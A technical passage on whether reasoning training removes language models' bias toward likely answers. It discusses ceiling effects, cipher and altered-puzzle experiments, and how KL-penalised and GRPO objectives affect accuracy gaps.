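The published scores are compatible with o1-preview being modestly less biased than GPT-4, equally biased or substantially more biased. With 100 sentences per condition, o1-preview's gap is 7 points wider than GPT-4's, with a standard error of about 8 points and a 95% confidence interval that runs from 9 points narrower to 23 points wider. In log-odds, the difference is 0.62, with a standard error of 0.55. These calculations treat every sentence as independent, but the unlikely sentences are altered versions of the likely ones and both models were tested on the same set, so an item-by-item comparison would probably be more precise.

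### Ceiling and floor effects

The next table shows how a model's results would vary with its overall accuracy if its log-odds gap stayed at GPT-4's 1.94. The second row is GPT-4's actual result, and the other rows are calculated.

| Likely sentences | Unlikely sentences | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.8% | 4 |
| 51% | 13% | 38 |
| 75% | 30% | 45 |
| 92% | 62% | 30 |
| 99% | 93% | 6 |
| 99.9% | 99.3% | 0.6 |

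Measured in log-odds, the bias is the same in every row, but the gap in percentage points is wide in the middle rows and almost disappears at both ends of the table. If a developer improved this model from 92% to 99.9% on likely sentences, the gap would fall from 30 points to less than one, and a test with 100 sentences per condition would often show no difference.

Something similar may have happened with the common and rare acronym tasks. GPT-4 scored 76% on the common task and 3% on the rare one, while o1-preview scored 100% and 99.9%. The gap shrank from 73 percentage points to 0.1, but these scores don't show whether the task's frequency still affected o1-preview. If GPT-4's log-odds gap of 4.6 had persisted, a model that got 99.9% on the rare task would make about one error in 100,000 on the common task, and would almost certainly score 100% on a test of 1,000 items. On sorting and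 ciphers, a gap did appear once McCoy and colleagues used harder items.

A test can also be too hard to show a difference, which is called a floor effect. In the journal version of the earlier study, McCoy and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 1.0 decoded none of the cipher sentences, so its accuracy was zero whether the answer was likely or unlikely. This equal accuracy doesn't show that Gemini 1.0 was free of the bias.

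Log-odds can't solve this problem, because the log-odds of 100% is infinity and the log-odds of 0% is negative infinity. When a model got every item in a condition wrong, McCoy and colleagues had to add a mild assumption about the likely size of the effects before they could fit the regression. Solving the problem requires a test on which the model gets some answers right and some wrong.

### Differences that are not statistically significant

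Suppose a new model decodes 92 of 100 likely sentences and 85 of 100 unlikely ones. The 7-point gap is not statistically significant, but that does not show that the model has no bias. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to 16 points, so the result is compatible with no gap or with one as large as 16 points.

In 2023 tests, McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-4 a chain-of-thought prompt and compared its decoding of ciphers with a shift of 13, which is common, and a shift of 2, which is rare. The difference was not significant (p = 0.22). Someone who saw only that result could have wrongly concluded that, when GPT-4 wrote out the steps, how common a cipher is no longer affected its decoding. But the difference between shifts of 13 and 12 was highly significant (p < 0.0001).

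The scoring method can also hide an effect. GPT-3.5 got nearly every sentence wrong when encoding into rot-13, and the likelihood of the input had no significant effect on its accuracy (p = 0.61). When McCoy and colleagues scored the same answers by the number of letters the model would have to change, add or delete to correct them, the effect was significant (p < 0.01).

To support a claim that the bias was removed, researchers would have to decide in advance how small a gap must be to ignore, then show that the whole confidence interval lies below that size. The closest result in the journal version is for Claude 3 on acronyms, where McCoy and colleagues found no significant effect of output probability (p = 0.38) with 1,000 items per condition. A test of that size would very probably have detected a gap like GPT-4's nine points, but it could have missed a gap of two or three points. The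 result also covers only one task, and Claude 3 was significantly more accurate on likely answers in the sentence tasks, so the acronym result doesn't show that the model lacked the bias.

### Extra tokens at equal accuracy

A reasoning model might reach equal accuracy on likely and unlikely answers by using more thinking tokens on the unlikely ones. o1-preview used more tokens on rare acronyms than on common ones.

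Suppose a later model decodes 98% of likely sentences and 98% of unlikely ones, but needs twice as many tokens for the unlikely ones. Its accuracy would show no bias, yet anyone using it on unlikely text would wait longer and probably pay more. The equal accuracy might also depend on the extra tokens. If so, a limit on chain-of-thought length would cut off more attempts at unlikely sentences, and the accuracy gap would return. Musawi and Lu's token limit, for example, cut off QwQ-32B's attempts at nonsense words.

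Limiting a model's tokens is one way to make a test harder, so training has not removed the bias if the gap returns under a tighter limit. If the gap doesn't return, the model probably used the extra tokens to recheck answers that were already right.

### Removal for practical purposes

This standard may seem too strict. If a model makes no more mistakes on unlikely answers than on likely ones in ordinary use, its users may have little reason to care that a contrived test can still show a difference.

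Unlikely sentences are rare in ordinary text, so McCoy and colleagues point out that a standard rot-13 test, made by encrypting sentences from natural text, would miss the bias. For someone decoding puzzle hints on a forum, the score that matters is o1-preview's 92% on likely sentences. The improvement from 13% to 47% on unlikely sentences is also useful, whether or not the gap between likely and unlikely sentences shrank.

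An average over ordinary text can hide a higher error rate on unlikely sentences. Suppose one sentence in 100 is as unlikely as those in the unlikely set. o1-preview's overall accuracy would be 91.6%, almost the same as on likely sentences. Yet the unlikely sentences would account for about 6% of its errors, compared with about 2% of GPT-4's. These errors are also hard to notice, because the wrong word often fits the sentence better than the right one.

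Users also can't rely on a model's own difficulty ratings to tell when it is likely to be wrong. In September 2023, McCoy and colleagues collected fifteen wrong answers from GPT-4's chat interface, on counting, article swapping and a rare cipher. After each one, they asked it how difficult the question had been on a scale from 1 to 10, and it answered 1 every time. Newer models may rate difficulty more accurately, but that needs testing too.

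Ordinary use also varies between users. A model may be free of the bias for practical purposes when it summarizes news stories but still make mistakes when it copies part numbers or unusual surnames. Someone checking a manuscript for misprints needs the model to reproduce the words that look wrong, so accuracy on unlikely text is the better guide for that work.

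## Tests that set the likely answer against the reasoning

Accuracy can show that a model has the bias, but not where in its chain of thought the bias acts. The model might write a wrong intermediate step because it is more likely text. It might get every step right but then give a wrong final answer that is more likely. Or it might work through several lines of reasoning and choose the one with the most plausible result.

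To test for this bias, researchers need readable chains of thought and tasks where the likely answer conflicts with the reasoning. They have used nonsense words, questions that a model first got wrong, and famous puzzles with a detail changed. Only the tests with nonsense words vary output probability directly. The others measure how strongly a model favours an answer or how familiar a puzzle is, and the effects of these may or may not have the same cause as the effect of output probability.

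### GPT-4's letters and its final answers

The most detailed evidence comes from older models without reasoning training. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, asked GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 to decode single words encoded with shift ciphers. They prompted each model to decode one letter per line and then write the whole word.

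Every answer was a string of seven letters that GPT-4's vocabulary splits into two tokens, so unusual fragments could not explain a difference between likely and unlikely strings. The researchers used GPT-2 to measure each string's likelihood and sorted the strings into five groups, from the most likely, such as "mariner" and "shrines", to the least likely, such as "xcbrouw". They tested GPT-4 on 100 strings from each group at all 25 possible shifts.

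They then fitted a logistic regression to GPT-4's results. If p is the chance of a correct answer and s is the shift, the model was

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log P(\text{input}) + \beta_2 \log P(\text{output}) + \beta_3 f(s) + \beta_4 s + \beta_5 \min(s,\, 26-s)$$

where f(s) is how often the shift occurs in web text. The last term counts the positions a letter must move if the model takes the shorter way round the alphabet. Output probability, the frequency of the shift and both measures of distance had significant effects (p < 10⁻¹⁵ for each). GPT-4 was therefore doing something like real decoding, with more mistakes when the decoding took more work, but the likelihood of the answer still affected its accuracy.

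GPT-4's accuracy ranged from 26% to 70% depending on how likely the word was. It scored nearly 100% on an equivalent task with numbers in place of letters, so it could do the arithmetic. The number task also removed the need to convert between letters and positions, which may account for some of the improvement.

For two shifts, Prabhakar and colleagues compared the letters in each chain with the final word. The next table rearranges their counts. Each row covers 100 words, and a chain counts as correct only if all seven letters are right.

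| Shift | Correct word | Correct chains | Wrong answer after a correct chain | Wrong chains | Right answer after a wrong chain | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Likely | 26 | 7 | 74 | 34 | 53% |
| 4 | Unlikely | 21 | 14 | 79 | 1 | 8% |
| 13 | Likely | 16 | 1 | 84 | 55 | 70% |
| 13 | Unlikely | 16 | 9 | 84 | 19 | 26% |

At a shift of 4, GPT-4 wrote 21 correct chains for unlikely words but gave the wrong answer after 14 of them. For likely words, it gave the wrong answer after 7 of 26 correct chains. Prabhakar and colleagues give the example of a chain that produces the letters S, T, A and Z. The answer should be "STAZ", but a model that favours likely text may write "STAY". If the correct answer is "STAY" and the chain has the last letter wrong, the same bias corrects it.

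This habit helped GPT-4 more often than it hurt. At a shift of 4, its accuracy was 45 points higher on likely words than on unlikely ones. GPT-4 gave the right word after a wrong chain of reasoning 34 times when the word was likely and once when it was unlikely, which accounts for 33 of those points.

The reasoning chains were about equally accurate for likely and unlikely words. At a shift of 13, GPT-4 wrote 16 correct chains in each condition, but its final accuracy was 70% for likely words and 26% for unlikely ones. In this experiment, the bias therefore acted almost entirely when the model combined the letters into its final answer.

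Better decoding would not have been enough to remove it. Suppose GPT-4 had written only correct chains at a shift of 4 but had overridden them as often as it did in the test. It would have scored 73% on likely words and 33% on unlikely ones. Copying its letters exactly would have nearly closed the gap, but at the cost of much lower accuracy on likely words. (The paper reports that copying would generally have raised accuracy across shifts, but it would have done so in only one of the four rows above.)

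GPT-4's accuracy did depend on writing out the letters. When the researchers told it to decode each letter silently and write an asterisk in its place, its accuracy fell to about what it achieved without a chain of thought. They also suggest that the model had a second way to reach the answer for the common shift of 13, because it had seen many examples of that shift in training. That would explain why it recovered 19 unlikely words from wrong chains at a shift of 13 but only one at a shift of 4.

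A model's answer can contradict its chain of reasoning for reasons other than likelihood bias. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) gave models worked solutions to mathematics problems in which every step was correct but the last line stated a wrong answer. Three models with about 7 billion parameters each followed the last line so consistently that they got at most 2% of the problems right. Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, repeated the wrong answer 30% of the time, and Qwen2.5-32B only about 1% of the time. The small models were copying the last answer they read, which was not likelier text than the right answer.

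One of those small models had been trained on chains of thought written by DeepSeek-R1, but that training did not protect it. However, Garcia tested how models read chains supplied to them, not chains they wrote, and training on R1's chains is not reinforcement learning. The result for Qwen2.5-32B also suggests that larger models may follow their own steps more reliably than small ones. Prabhakar and colleagues could attribute GPT-4's contradictions to likelihood because they compared likely words with unlikely ones.

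### Two possible causes in o1

McCoy and colleagues cite the cipher experiment when discussing why o1-preview still did better on likely answers. The experiment supports their first suggestion, that the model slips toward likelier words as it generates text.

Second, they suggest that o1 may favour lines of reasoning that end in a plausible result. This could bias the answer even if the model wrote each line of reasoning without bias, or it could add to an existing bias.

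The two causes would leave different traces in a readable chain. A bias in generation would produce letters that drift toward a familiar word, or a final word that does not match the letters. A bias in choice would produce a chain that reaches the right decoding and then abandons it for something more sensible. In Musawi and Lu's tests, the chains from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 both showed something like the start of this second pattern, because they included doubts about correct decodings that were nonsense. R1 still gave the correct decoding as its answer.

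Reasoning training could affect the two causes differently. The reward applies to a whole chain of reasoning, so it discourages a model from miscopying letters whenever another attempt at the same question copies them correctly. But it also rewards a model for doubting strange results if strange results on the training questions usually come from mistakes.

### First answers that survive the reasoning

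A model may favour an answer before it writes any reasoning. If it then writes reasoning that supports that answer, the bias has affected the steps themselves, and the final answer will agree with them.

Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, looked for this in three conventional models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They used multiple-choice questions and took the probability that a model gave each option when answering directly as a measure of its initial belief. A belief was strong if nearly all the probability fell on one option. They then prompted the model to write a chain R for the question Q before giving its answer A, and split the process into two stages:

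$$P(A, R \mid Q) = P(R \mid Q) \times P(A \mid Q, R)$$

The first factor covers writing the reasoning chain, and the second covers drawing an answer from it. Four stronger models judged which option each chain supported, so the two factors could be measured separately.

When Mistral-7B already strongly favoured one answer to a common-sense question, its chain of reasoning usually supported that answer. The chain was also shorter and gave fewer reasons for rejecting the alternatives. As the model became more confident in wrong answers, more of its errors came from chains that led to the wrong answer, while its ability to follow the chain stayed fairly stable. GPT-4 had shown the opposite pattern on ciphers, where its chains were about equally good but its final answers differed. This may be because each step in solving a cipher is fixed, whereas almost any answer to a common-sense question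 can be argued for.

These correlations come from models that were prompted to reason, so they don't measure the effect of reasoning training. Wan and colleagues also calculated belief from the average log-probability of an option's tokens after the question. That measure depends on both how natural the wording is and how well the option answers the question, so it doesn't isolate the likelihood of the text.

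Shen and Yao (2026), in *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, ran a simpler test on newer models, including Qwen3-8B, which can reason at length. They had each model answer the same questions twice, first directly and then after full reasoning. After reasoning, Qwen3-8B repeated its wrong answer on 26% of the questions it had first got wrong in MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge), 36% in DetectBench (reading) and 62% in MuSR (questions about short stories). The rates for a larger model, Qwen3-Next-80B, were similar at 32%, 35% and 59%.

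Reasoning therefore often changed a wrong answer, at least outside MuSR. The rates are hard to compare between tests, because MMLU-Pro offers up to ten options and MuSR only a few, so a model that guessed afresh each time would repeat its mistakes more often on MuSR. A repeated mistake also doesn't show that the first answer influenced the second, because a model that lacks a fact or misreads the question can make the same mistake twice.

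Comparing a model's direct answers with its reasoned ones measures the effect of a chain of thought in a trained model. It doesn't measure the effect of the training, because the same trained model gives both answers. This limitation applies to all the comparisons below in which researchers switch a model's thinking mode on or off.

Shen and Yao also tested how Qwen3-8B chooses between two of its own answers, which is close to McCoy and colleagues' second suggestion. On questions where the model's answer partway through the reasoning differed from its answer at the end, they had it choose between the two without labels showing which was which. It chose the later answer at least 95% of the time. When only the earlier answer was right, it chose correctly in 0% of cases on MuSR and 6.7% on MMLU-Pro.

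The model clearly favoured the later answer, but the study doesn't show that the likelihood of the text was the reason. Shen and Yao think the model favours answers that come from longer reasoning. It may also choose the later answer for the same reasons that it produced that answer.

Models also tended to stick with wrong answers in *TuringSpace* (2026), a set of interactive visual puzzles. In an analysis of failures, they switched from a wrong first belief to the correct one in only 6.5% of attempts, almost always after the screen showed that the puzzle could no longer be solved. Because the analysis looked at failures, it understates how often models correct themselves. Some cases still resemble what GPT-4 did on the cipher. In one, a model correctly computed where a falling block would land but then submitted the position it had chosen at the start. However, the wrong beliefs were often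 misreadings of the screen, so a bias toward likely text may not have played any part.

### Strong associations and new evidence

If persistent errors come only from missing facts, they should disappear when the model knows the facts. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question described someone who could be either of the two, then added a fact that ruled one out. For example, a physicist who did not formulate special relativity could be Enrico Fermi but not Albert Einstein, yet a model might still answer "Einstein" because his name is strongly associated with relativity.

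The researchers also asked about each of the two relevant facts separately. The table gives error rates in per cent for all questions and for those where the model got both facts right.

| Model | All questions, less thinking | All questions, more thinking | Facts known, less thinking | Facts known, more thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9 | 6.2 | 19.0 | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.2 | 10.6 | 34.5 | 6.0 |
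| GPT-5.2 | 11.8 | 10.3 | 7.9 | 6.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 2.5 | 3.1 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

Every model made some errors despite knowing the facts. More thinking removed most of these errors for Claude and DeepSeek and a few for GPT. Gemini made slightly more errors with more thinking, though this could be chance. Gemini also helped write the questions, which makes its low error rates less informative. When the prompt included full profiles of both scientists, six of the eight settings produced no errors, so the models' difficulty was in recalling the right fact when they needed it.

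Hu and colleagues attribute the errors to associations that are common in pretraining data. They support this with a theorem, but it assumes that the details of the prompt do not change the relative weight of the two candidates, which largely guarantees the conclusion that the more common association prevails. They did not measure how often any association appeared in the training data.

The study measured each scientist's fame by the length, page views and external links of their Wikipedia page. In every setting, models made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one. With more thinking, GPT-5.2 chose the wrong scientist 8.2% of the time when that person was the more famous and 13.5% of the time otherwise. This counts against a general preference for familiar names, which would have led to more errors when the wrong scientist was more famous. Models might still prefer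 a particular association, such as one between a scientist and an award, but that remains a guess until someone counts how often the associations occur.

The largest effect of thinking comes from an experiment in which knowledge from pretraining plays almost no part. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) uses conversations about invented things with names such as "Kitylu" and "Atool". Each conversation sets out some general rules and then adds one fact at a time. After each fact, the model has to state whether a conclusion still follows. The paper compares accuracy on facts that support the model's current answer with accuracy on facts that should overturn it.

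In conversations about general rules and their exceptions, Qwen3-32B with thinking off was 67 percentage points more accurate on supporting facts. With thinking on, the difference was one point. In conversations where things inherit properties from their categories, turning thinking on reduced the difference from 30 points to 7.

Thinking was not necessary for a small difference and did not always produce one. Gemma-4-12B and Gemma-4-31B, which the researchers list as ordinary instruction-tuned models, had differences of only 8 and 9 points on the first type. GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model, had a difference of 67 points on that type and none on the second. It recognized that a fact weakened the conclusion 95% of the time, but gave the right revised answer only 20% of the time.

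Sadhu and colleagues used invented words so that models couldn't rely on what they remembered about the real world. Their results therefore concern beliefs formed during a conversation, not a preference for text that was common in training. The change in Qwen3-32B shows that a long chain of thought can undo an answer the model has just given, but it doesn't show that the chain can undo a preference built up over pretraining.

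### Familiar puzzles with a changed answer

Altered puzzles test that older kind of preference. Researchers take a puzzle that appears all over the Internet and change a detail so that the famous solution no longer applies. A model that follows the familiar text may repeat that solution instead of working out the new answer.

Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, altered 97 puzzles to make them trivial. In one of the original puzzles, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and when two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. The question is whether they can all end up the same colour, and a short proof shows that they can't. If there are 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, they can, because each purple one can meet a yellow one and both turn maroon.

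All ten models did worse on the trivial versions than on the originals. OpenAI's o1 fell from 87% to 60%, its successor o3 from 88% to 74%, and GPT-4o from 75% to 20%. On the altered chameleon puzzle, o1 reached the right conclusion, but it did so by working through the old proof and finding that the contradiction no longer arose.

A low score on the trivial version could have other causes, so the researchers also rewrote 64 of the altered puzzles in a new setting, for instance by changing the chameleons to football fans. The rewritten puzzles have the same logic but no longer resemble a famous text. Accuracy is in per cent, and the first five models are reasoning models.

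| Model | Original | Altered | Altered and reworded | Gain from rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 73 | 75 | 80 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80 | 67 | 73 | 6 |
| o1 | 77 | 50 | 59 | 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 55 | 66 | 11 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 66 | 36 | 48 | 12 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67 | 55 | 63 | 8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52 | 41 | 50 | 9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67 | 53 | 70 | 17 |
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 52 | 19 |

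Every model did better once the familiar wording was gone. The gain averages about 9 points for the reasoning models and 13 for the others, but with 64 puzzles each figure is uncertain by roughly 8 points, so this is weak evidence that the two groups differ. Malek and colleagues also compared finished models that differ in much more than reasoning training. They measured the effect of a puzzle's familiarity, not of its answer's likelihood, since "yes" is no rarer in text than "no".

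Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) made the closest comparisons in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*. They altered 84 mathematics problems from the AIME competition and the MATH500 collection, and wrote 80 variants of ten classic puzzles. They then tested models in pairs and prompted every model to reason step by step, so both members of a pair wrote a chain of thought. In the first four rows below, the two figures are for the same model with thinking off and on. In the last two, they are for a conventional model and its reasoning counterpart.

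| Pair | Altered AIME | Altered MATH500 | Altered puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 43 / 30 | 47 / 31 | 68 / 37 |
| Qwen3-235B | 43 / 21 | 54 / 23 | 65 / 38 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 / 47 | 36 / 32 | 73 / 53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52 / 46 | 50 / 48 | 66 / 66 |
| DeepSeek-V3 / R1 | 46 / 40 | 47 / 38 | 54 / 51 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct / QwQ-32B | 46 / 42 | 41 / 35 | 30 / 38 |

Long reasoning almost never helped, and it greatly lowered the scores of the two Qwen3 models. The pairs in the last two rows are the closest to a test of reasoning training. The reasoning model scored 3 to 9 points lower in five of those six comparisons, but the paper's margins of error overlap in all five. In the sixth, QwQ-32B scored 8 points higher than its partner on the puzzles, and the margins don't overlap. As in *CipherBank*, comparing V3 with R1 doesn't isolate the effect of the rewards.

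The models usually registered the changed condition. On the puzzles, Jang and colleagues had another model judge whether each chain of reasoning took in the conditions at the start, and Qwen3-32B passed 96% of the time with thinking on and 84% with it off. Its reasoning then returned to the familiar version. One reasoning model was told that a pair of rabbits was permanently infertile, but it interpreted this as temporary infertility and gave the Fibonacci sequence, the answer to a famous puzzle about breeding rabbits. In another case, a model treated the statement that a problem was not the Tower of Hanoi as a typo.

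In these chains, the model generated the right interpretation and then rejected it for one that seemed more plausible, rather than slipping toward a likelier word. This fits McCoy and colleagues' second suggestion better than their first. The rejection may have been reasonable, because strange conditions in real questions often are mistakes, and Jang and colleagues accept that suspecting an error is not wrong in itself. When they added a note to take the conditions as written, Qwen3-32B's score on the altered AIME problems rose from 30% to as much as 43%, still far below its 73% on the originals.

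When Qwen3-32B was allowed to reason for longer, it did worse on the altered AIME problems but better on the familiar originals. Raising the limit from 2,000 to 10,000 tokens lowered the share of altered problems it solved from 51% to 36% and raised the share of original problems from 29% to 57%.

In *DERELAB*, thinking almost eliminated Qwen3-32B's resistance to new evidence, but on altered puzzles the same model did much worse with thinking on. One explanation that fits both results is that a long chain of thought helps a model revise a belief it formed a few lines earlier, but also gives it more chances to recall a solution it saw many times in pretraining. The tasks differ in many ways, so this explanation is uncertain.

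Most of these models date from early 2025 or before, but newer ones still show some of the same behaviour. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) gave nine models questions that sounded like riddles but had plain, literal answers. The models looked for a trick in about half of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly avoided this and had the highest accuracy, at 91%. In *BrainBench* (2026), models averaged 40% on questions such as whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash, where the usual advice to walk short distances is wrong because the car has to be there. Both papers measure how a question's resemblance to a familiar type affects models' answers, but neither separates the effect of reasoning training from that of general ability.

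*ReverseMath* (2026) contains a final answer that contradicts the chain of thought before it, much as "STAY" does. The researchers rewrote mathematics problems so that models had to find a different quantity, and models sometimes gave the original answer anyway. In one case, the model correctly worked out the answer, −1, but objected that a number of feet cannot be negative and invented a calculation that led to 20, the answer to the original problem. Such errors seemed rarer on problems from newer benchmarks, which models are less likely to have seen in training.

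That pattern suggests memory of particular problems, which is narrower than a preference for likely text. A model can memorize an answer that is unlikely as text, such as an arbitrary number. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026), which altered puzzles about unfamiliar languages, acknowledges that its results cannot distinguish a memorized answer from a guess based on better-known languages. It proposes writing new puzzles in extinct languages, so that no model could have memorized the solutions.

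## What the training objective predicts

Most of the tests so far compared finished models. Another kind of evidence comes from the mathematics of reasoning training, which predicts how much rewards should raise a model's accuracy on a question, depending on how well the model answers it at the start.

### The optimum with a KL penalty

Let π₀(y) be the probability that a model gives to an output y before training, where an output is the whole text of a chain of thought and a final answer. Let π(y) be the probability after training and r(y) the reward. Training with a KL penalty aims to maximize

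$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The first term is the average reward. The KL divergence is zero if the model hasn't changed, and it grows as the model moves probability onto outputs that used to be unlikely. The coefficient β sets the size of the penalty for that movement.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give the solution:

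$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. They read it as an application of Bayes' rule, with the old model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. A short proof appears in the work of Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*. The objective equals β times the difference between ln Z and KL(π‖π*). Since ln Z doesn't depend on π and a KL divergence is never negative, the objective is largest when π equals π*.

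Now suppose the reward is 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one. Training multiplies the probability of every correct output by e^(1/β) and leaves the others alone, before dividing everything by Z. If p is the total probability of the correct outputs, then

$$\ln\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} + \frac{1}{\beta}$$

The log-odds of a correct answer therefore rise by 1/β on every question. If the log-odds start higher on a question with a likely answer than on one with an unlikely answer, the gap is the same after training.

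The table below shows the results for two questions, which the model initially gets right 50% and 1% of the time.

| β | Started at 50% | Started at 1% | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 1% | 49 |
| 1 | 73% | 3% | 70 |
| 0.25 | 98% | 36% | 63 |
| 0.15 | 99.9% | 89% | 11 |
| 0.1 | 99.995% | 99.6% | 0.4 |

The log-odds gap is 4.6 in every row, but the gap in percentage points closes as β falls to zero because both accuracies approach 100%, the same ceiling effect as before.

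The second question lags at β = 0.25 because the penalty for moving probability is too large. Answering correctly every time incurs a penalty of β ln(1/p). This is 0.17 for the first question, less than the extra reward of 0.5, but 1.15 for the second, more than the extra reward of 0.99.

The formula for π* is standard, but the conclusion about the gap is a deduction from it that depends on several assumptions. The first is that training optimizes each question separately, as if the model could change one answer without affecting any other. The second is that training runs until it reaches the optimum. The third is that nothing the model learns on one question carries over to another, so its answer probabilities stay the same for any question that never appears in training.

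The starting probability p is the chance of a correct answer given the question. It differs from output probability because it depends on how well the model processes the question as well as on how likely the answer is as text. The formula preserves any initial difference in log-odds, whether or not likelihood bias caused it.

### GRPO and training without a penalty

GRPO divides each reward by the standard deviation of its group, which changes the result. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, analysed GRPO as a series of rounds, each of which runs to its own optimum. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, his formula for the pass rate p after round n amounts to

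$$\ln\frac{p_n}{1-p_n} = \ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} + \frac{1}{\beta\sqrt{p_{n-1}(1-p_{n-1})}}$$

In the first round, the log-odds rise by 2/β on a question that starts at 50% and by about 10/β on one that starts at 1%, so the gap between them narrows. On a question that starts at 90%, they rise by 3.3/β, so the gap between it and the 50% question widens. GRPO with a penalty can therefore narrow or widen the log-odds gap between two questions, depending on where they start.

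The penalties developers use are often too small to matter much at the optimum. Under the formula for plain rewards, the coefficient of 0.04 from *DeepSeekMath* would let training raise the probability of a correct answer from one in a billion to 99%. R1-Zero's penalty was far weaker, and each time DeepSeek replaced the reference model, the log-odds could rise again from a new starting point. If a bias toward likely text survives such training, it is more likely because the training never reaches its optimum than because of the penalty.

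Many recipes drop the penalty. *ARMOR* (2026) reports that the penalty pulls a model back toward its weaker initial state. In *PrAg-PO* (2026), a penalty coefficient of 0.04 delayed training collapse but gave substantially lower accuracy than the paper's own method.

Without a penalty, a model gets the highest possible reward if all its probability is on correct outputs, however it divides the probability among them. It then has no accuracy gap on the training questions. But it may still give some correct outputs more probability than others, because it can word the same reasoning in many ways.

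In an example from Dymetman, a base model gives probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18 to three correct outputs and 0.25 to each of two wrong ones. As the penalty for diverging from the base model shrinks to zero, the probabilities of the correct outputs approach 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36, which keeps the ratios between them. With no penalty at all, the reward doesn't favor these ratios over any others.

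*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) analyses this case in a simplified model with no penalty and no shared parameters, where the correct output that starts out most probable ends up with all the probability. Since every correct output gets the same reward, the paper attributes this collapse to the way training proceeds. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes it to the objective of maximizing expected reward, which a KL penalty can only counteract.

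A small penalty may not preserve the ratios in practice either, because a real model can't represent every possible distribution. Dymetman compares two imperfect alternatives for the same five outputs. One is correct 93% of the time and stays close to the old ratios, while the other is correct 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single output. The second scores higher by his formulas whenever β is below about 0.06. *ARMOR* points out that the penalty is also lopsided, because it discourages a model from producing text that is unlikely under the reference model but doesn't discourage it from abandoning correct outputs that the reference model could produce.

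Training could therefore remove the accuracy gap on a set of questions while making the model's reasoning more conventional. On a task with one correct answer, this would hurt only if reaching the answer required unusual reasoning.

### Correct answers that never appear in the samples

The formulas above assume that training accounts for every possible output. In practice, a program draws a few outputs for each question and rewards only those. If a correct answer has probability p, the chance that it appears at least once in n samples is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

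| Probability of a correct answer | 8 samples | 16 samples | 128 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 34% | 56% | 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 8% | 15% | 72% |
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 1.6% | 12% |

R1-Zero used 16 samples per question. With that many, an answer of probability 0.001 would take about 63 passes over the question, on average, to appear. Until then, GRPO makes no update from that question, so training seldom reinforces very unlikely answers.

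GRPO gives a rare success a large advantage. One correct answer among 16 has an advantage of about 3.9, compared with 1 for each correct answer when half the group is right. Questions the model has mastered also stop contributing. At a pass rate of 99%, all 16 samples are correct 85% of the time, and the group again produces no update. More of the training therefore goes to harder questions, but only those the model sometimes answers correctly.

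### Objectives as functions of the pass rate

A model that hasn't finished training may have a larger or smaller gap than the optimum implies. How the gap changes along the way depends on how much weight the objective gives to hard questions. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that several common methods maximize the average over questions of some increasing function h(p) of the pass rate:

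- Basic reinforcement learning, which maximizes expected reward, uses p itself.
- Rejection sampling, which trains only on the correct samples, comes close to using ln p.
- GRPO comes close to using 2 arcsin √p when the groups are large.

They also note that dividing by the variance in GRPO instead of the standard deviation would give something close to the log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)).

The slope of h determines how strongly training responds to a possible improvement. For expected reward, the slope is 1 at every pass rate. For ln p, it is 1/p, which is 2 at a pass rate of 50% and 100 at a pass rate of 1%. For GRPO, it is 1/√(p(1−p)), which is 2 at 50% and about 10 at 1%.

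To see how this affects the gap, suppose training adjusts each question's log-odds directly, in small steps and without a penalty. Each step then raises the log-odds in proportion to h′(p) × p(1−p), where h′ is the slope of h. The next table shows the calculated state of training when a question that started at 50% reaches 98%.

| Objective | Question that started at 1% | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|
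| Before training | 1% | 4.6 |
| Expected reward | 2% | 7.7 |
| GRPO, large groups | 8% | 6.3 |
| Log-odds | 33% | 4.6 |
| ln p | 98% | 0.1 |

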